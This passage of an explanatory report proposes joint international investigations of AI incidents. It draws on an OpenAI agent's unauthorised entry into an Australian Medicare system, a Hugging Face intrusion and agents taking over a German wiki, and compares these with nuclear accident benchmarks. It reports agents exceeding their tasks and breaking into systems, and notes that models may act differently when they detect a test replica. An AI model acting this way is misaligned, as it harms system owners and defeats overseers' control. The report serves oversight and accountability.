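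In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes the most relevant ones:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it developed.

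These are recommendations to officials that create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Binding rules would come from legislation planned for 2027. The government also announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that do not report incidents quickly or do not allow independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would do the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

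The review's full report remains secret, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the report shows that the government's cyber protections are really good, but nobody outside government can check this. By contrast, even the summary reports of the Fukushima benchmark gave each team's results, including those that later proved wrong.

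### Other incidents

OpenAI has acknowledged several incidents, including the Medicare case, and outsiders learned of them in different ways. In the Hugging Face case, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI (iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). Earlier in the year, a group of agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*.

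Governments had trouble getting answers even about publicly known incidents. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face case on 24 July, it did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier. In the United States, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions due by 24 August, but only the Republican Speaker could have arranged for testimony under oath, according to Stanciuc (2026).

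### Reporting rules and outside access

Several arrangements contain some part of a joint investigation, but none of them combines shared evidence, several independent teams and a published comparison.

The OECD agreed definitions of AI incidents and hazards in 2024, and in February 2025 it published a common framework for describing incidents so that reports from different countries are comparable. Australia's review also mentions the country's part in a global approach to common reporting standards. A shared reporting format is a reasonable first step, and the nuclear projects needed something similar before teams could compare their calculations. But the format records what somebody already knows about an incident and does not give anyone access to the model.

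The **EU's AI Act** goes further by imposing legal duties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, are to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. They must also investigate each incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems.

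The rule against altering the system is the Act's closest equivalent to leaving a wrecked reactor alone until inspectors arrive. However, the Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a similar breach in Europe might not have qualified as a serious incident. Near misses of this kind are often the most useful to study because people can learn from them before serious harm occurs.

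An international network of government AI institutes, formed in November 2024, has run joint exercises in which several members tested the same models on the same tasks. In 2025 these included tests of agents. The exercises are much like a nuclear round-robin and were mainly meant to improve testing methods. They give the institutes practice in agreeing on a set-up and explaining why their results differ. But the institutes chose the tasks in advance, whereas an investigation has to start from an unplanned event.

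METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, probably had the deepest access of any outside group. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gave it internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment was published in November 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The assessment did not concern an incident, but it is a realistic guide to what a company might allow. One trusted group could see the data and publish its judgement, which everyone else had to take partly on trust.

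### Proposals for an investigation body

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a permanent investigator for AI, a National Algorithms Safety Board, inspired by the American board that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. A year later Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight recorder. In 2025 Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan wrote that, to explain a failure by an AI agent, an investigator would need, among other things, the agent's activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools it had used. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had all of these, but none were available to the public.

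The US National Transportation Safety Board is an attractive model because it investigates accidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. American law bars the use of its conclusions about the cause of an accident in lawsuits for damages. The board lets manufacturers take part in the technical work because they know the aircraft best, but it writes the conclusions itself. Doing the same in nuclear investigations would avoid the conflict of interest that the IAE had in the Fukushima benchmark.

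One objection is that there are too few people to do the work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants clear requirements for the skills of those who test models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where these people were in the government's plan (Information Age). A second objection is about priorities. Ciaran Martin could not see why an agent reading a website deserved so much attention when the FBI appeared to have suffered a far more serious breach. An investigation body would need a threshold for which incidents to investigate, and would have to set it before it knew how serious an incident was.

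Others object to a no-blame approach. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to matter (Bot Mutiny). Criminal liability does not rule out a separate technical investigation, but it would make companies more careful about what they gave investigators.

AI incidents can also be harder to detect than plane crashes, which are rare and obvious and leave wreckage as evidence. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching billions of runs, so an investigative body that waited for a report could miss most of its cases.

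### How the evidence differs

Physical evidence from a reactor is hard to reach, but it is not easily lost. Crews cut steel from the Three Mile Island vessel almost eleven years after the accident, and the heat marks were still there. An engineer can read an AI system's logs in minutes, but a routine deletion rule can destroy them just as quickly. OpenAI could reconstruct the June breach in August only because it still had the records.

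| | Damaged reactor | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| How long the evidence lasts | Decades | As long as the company keeps it |
| Record of events | A few instruments, many of which failed | Potentially every action the agent took |
| Sharing | Each laboratory gets a different piece | Every team can have an identical copy |
| Repeating the accident | Only in simulations or small experiments | The same model can attempt the task thousands of times |
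| Main obstacle | Radiation and access | Trade secrets and security |

The comparison in this table is an inference from the nuclear projects and the Medicare case. It favours AI in two respects. Identical copies of a model would prevent disputes like the one over steel sample F-5 from Three Mile Island. Investigators can also rerun an AI model's task from the beginning to see how often it fails, whereas they cannot repeat the meltdown at Fukushima Unit 2 to see how often the vessel fails.

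The copies also pose the greatest danger. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are its developer's most valuable secret, and anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. If ten laboratories each held a copy, a thief would have ten places to try. Outside teams could instead run their tests on the developer's computers. This is much safer, but it leaves the developer in control of the evidence, and the teams would need a way to confirm that they were testing the right model.

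A model in training is also harder to investigate because its weights keep changing. The Medicare breach took place during training and evaluation. If the agent's model was still being trained at the time, a copy from a week later would differ slightly, and the exact version from June may no longer exist.

### A joint study of one incident

Suppose four national AI institutes wanted to find out why OpenAI's agent exceeded its task. The following hypothetical design for their investigation uses invented figures and has four stages.

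1. **Preserve a snapshot.** As soon as the company finds the incident, it saves the weights, the agent's instructions and tools, and the complete log. It gives an outside body a digital fingerprint of these files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. This copies the practice of recording where each piece of steel came from before cutting it up. It fails if the company finds the incident after deleting the files, or decides for itself what belongs in the snapshot.
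2. **Prepare a common data package.** Every team receives the same task, permissions and timeline, and a sealed replica of the websites as they were that day. The model is TEPCO's database for the Fukushima benchmark, and the danger is again that one error misleads every team. Services Australia should therefore supply its own server records separately, so that the teams can check them against OpenAI's log.
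3. **Reproduce the incident blind.** The teams see the log only up to the point where the agent began to have trouble. Each runs the agent many times from there and submits its results before anyone sees the rest. The nearest nuclear precedent is the first Fukushima benchmark. The step fails if the teams learn the answers early, as they did in the second.
4. **Compare.** The teams compare their results with one another and then with the rest of the log. This is the ordinary practice of a benchmark, and agreement between the teams is just as hard to interpret.

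The third stage can need thousands of runs, because an agent can behave differently each time. The arithmetic is the same as for finding a rare kind of fuel debris in random samples. If the agent exceeds its task in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, a team has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour in 100 runs and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. A team that stopped at 100 might well report that it could not reproduce the incident, even though its set-up was sound.

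Suppose each team does 1,000 runs, and the agent exceeds its task 12 times for team A and 3 times for team B. Counts like these vary by roughly their square root, so the difference of 9 has an uncertainty of about √(12 + 3) ≈ 3.9. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 50, so something in the two set-ups probably differs, such as how long each team lets the agent keep trying. This is the user effect again, but with AI the teams can swap set-ups and find the cause in days.

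The teams could then change one condition at a time. If the rate falls from 12 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 when the website makes the figure easy to find, the difficulty of finding it is probably part of the cause. If the rate stays at 12 in 1,000, they should look for other causes, such as what the training rewarded. No Fukushima team could run this kind of experiment on the real reactors.

The replica is the weakest part. It has to be sealed off from the live internet, where running the agent could cause another breach, but a model may behave differently if it can tell the websites are fake. A team could also keep adjusting the replica until the agent breaks in, which would repeat the error of the fitted Fukushima reconstructions. Investigators would still need the log to establish what the model did on 19 June, because even a perfect replica shows only what it tends to do.

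### Whether the nuclear precedent transfers

Most of the arguments here are inferences from the nuclear record, except where they have a named source.

Joint investigations of AI incidents could be faster than the nuclear projects. The Three Mile Island vessel project began almost nine years after the accident, and the first Fukushima benchmark after 20 months. These projects were slow mostly because of radiation, negotiations and missing data. AI incidents involve no radiation, and standing agreements could shorten the delays from negotiations and missing data. Speed matters because developers replace their models within months, so a study on the nuclear timetable would explain a model that nobody uses. Such a study could still be useful if the developer trains the model's successors in a similar way.

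**Rivalry between companies** is a more serious obstacle. The Fukushima reactors were decades old and beyond repair, yet Japan needed diplomatic agreements before the manufacturers could share their designs. An unreleased AI model is worth far more to a competitor. Anthropic's redactions show that a company may withhold evidence for competitive reasons, even from readers of an assessment it agreed to. However, OpenAI has publicly offered to work with Australia on disclosure, and both companies have called for global defences against AI threats, according to The Straits Times. Such offers are easy to make but would be harder to keep if investigators asked for a model's weights. It would be easier to begin with a model that its developer has already replaced.

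**Rivalry between states** also limits membership. Russia was no longer part of the NEA's projects after 2022, and China is not in FACE. Governments are likely to be stricter about who joins an AI investigation, since a detailed account of how an agent entered a government system could help an attacker. A smaller group of allied countries could still do useful work, as the eleven countries in the vessel project did, but the states left out might give its findings little weight.

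**Liability** can discourage companies from sharing evidence, but without the threat of a penalty they have less reason to report incidents at all, and OpenAI waited four weeks to do so. The nuclear projects left fault to separate inquiries, which made it easier for owners to share evidence. Australia is considering both a new criminal offence and protection for companies that disclose incidents, similar to its existing limits on how agencies may use what they learn from victims of cyber attacks. The two can coexist if the protection covers only the disclosure and not the underlying conduct, but a company's lawyers may still advise it to say little. The current law is also unsettled. The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI gains unauthorised access, and Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped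 charges because it had broken no law.

The largest difference is that AI incidents require no clean-up. Japan needs to locate hundreds of tonnes of melted fuel and will need help with it for decades. According to Gibson, OpenAI responded to the breaches by restricting its agents' network access and expanding its monitoring. It needed no foreign laboratory to do this. A company in that position gains little from outside investigators except credibility.

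The pressure would have to come from something else, most plausibly the law. Australia's planned penalties for companies that refuse independent checks could provide it, if parliament passes them and the regulator can obtain evidence from servers in another country. Australia also has some bargaining power because, according to The Straits Times, it is a key location for AI data centres. Several countries would have more if they acted together, and they have a reason to, because OpenAI's agents had affected websites in Australia, Germany and the United States within a few months.
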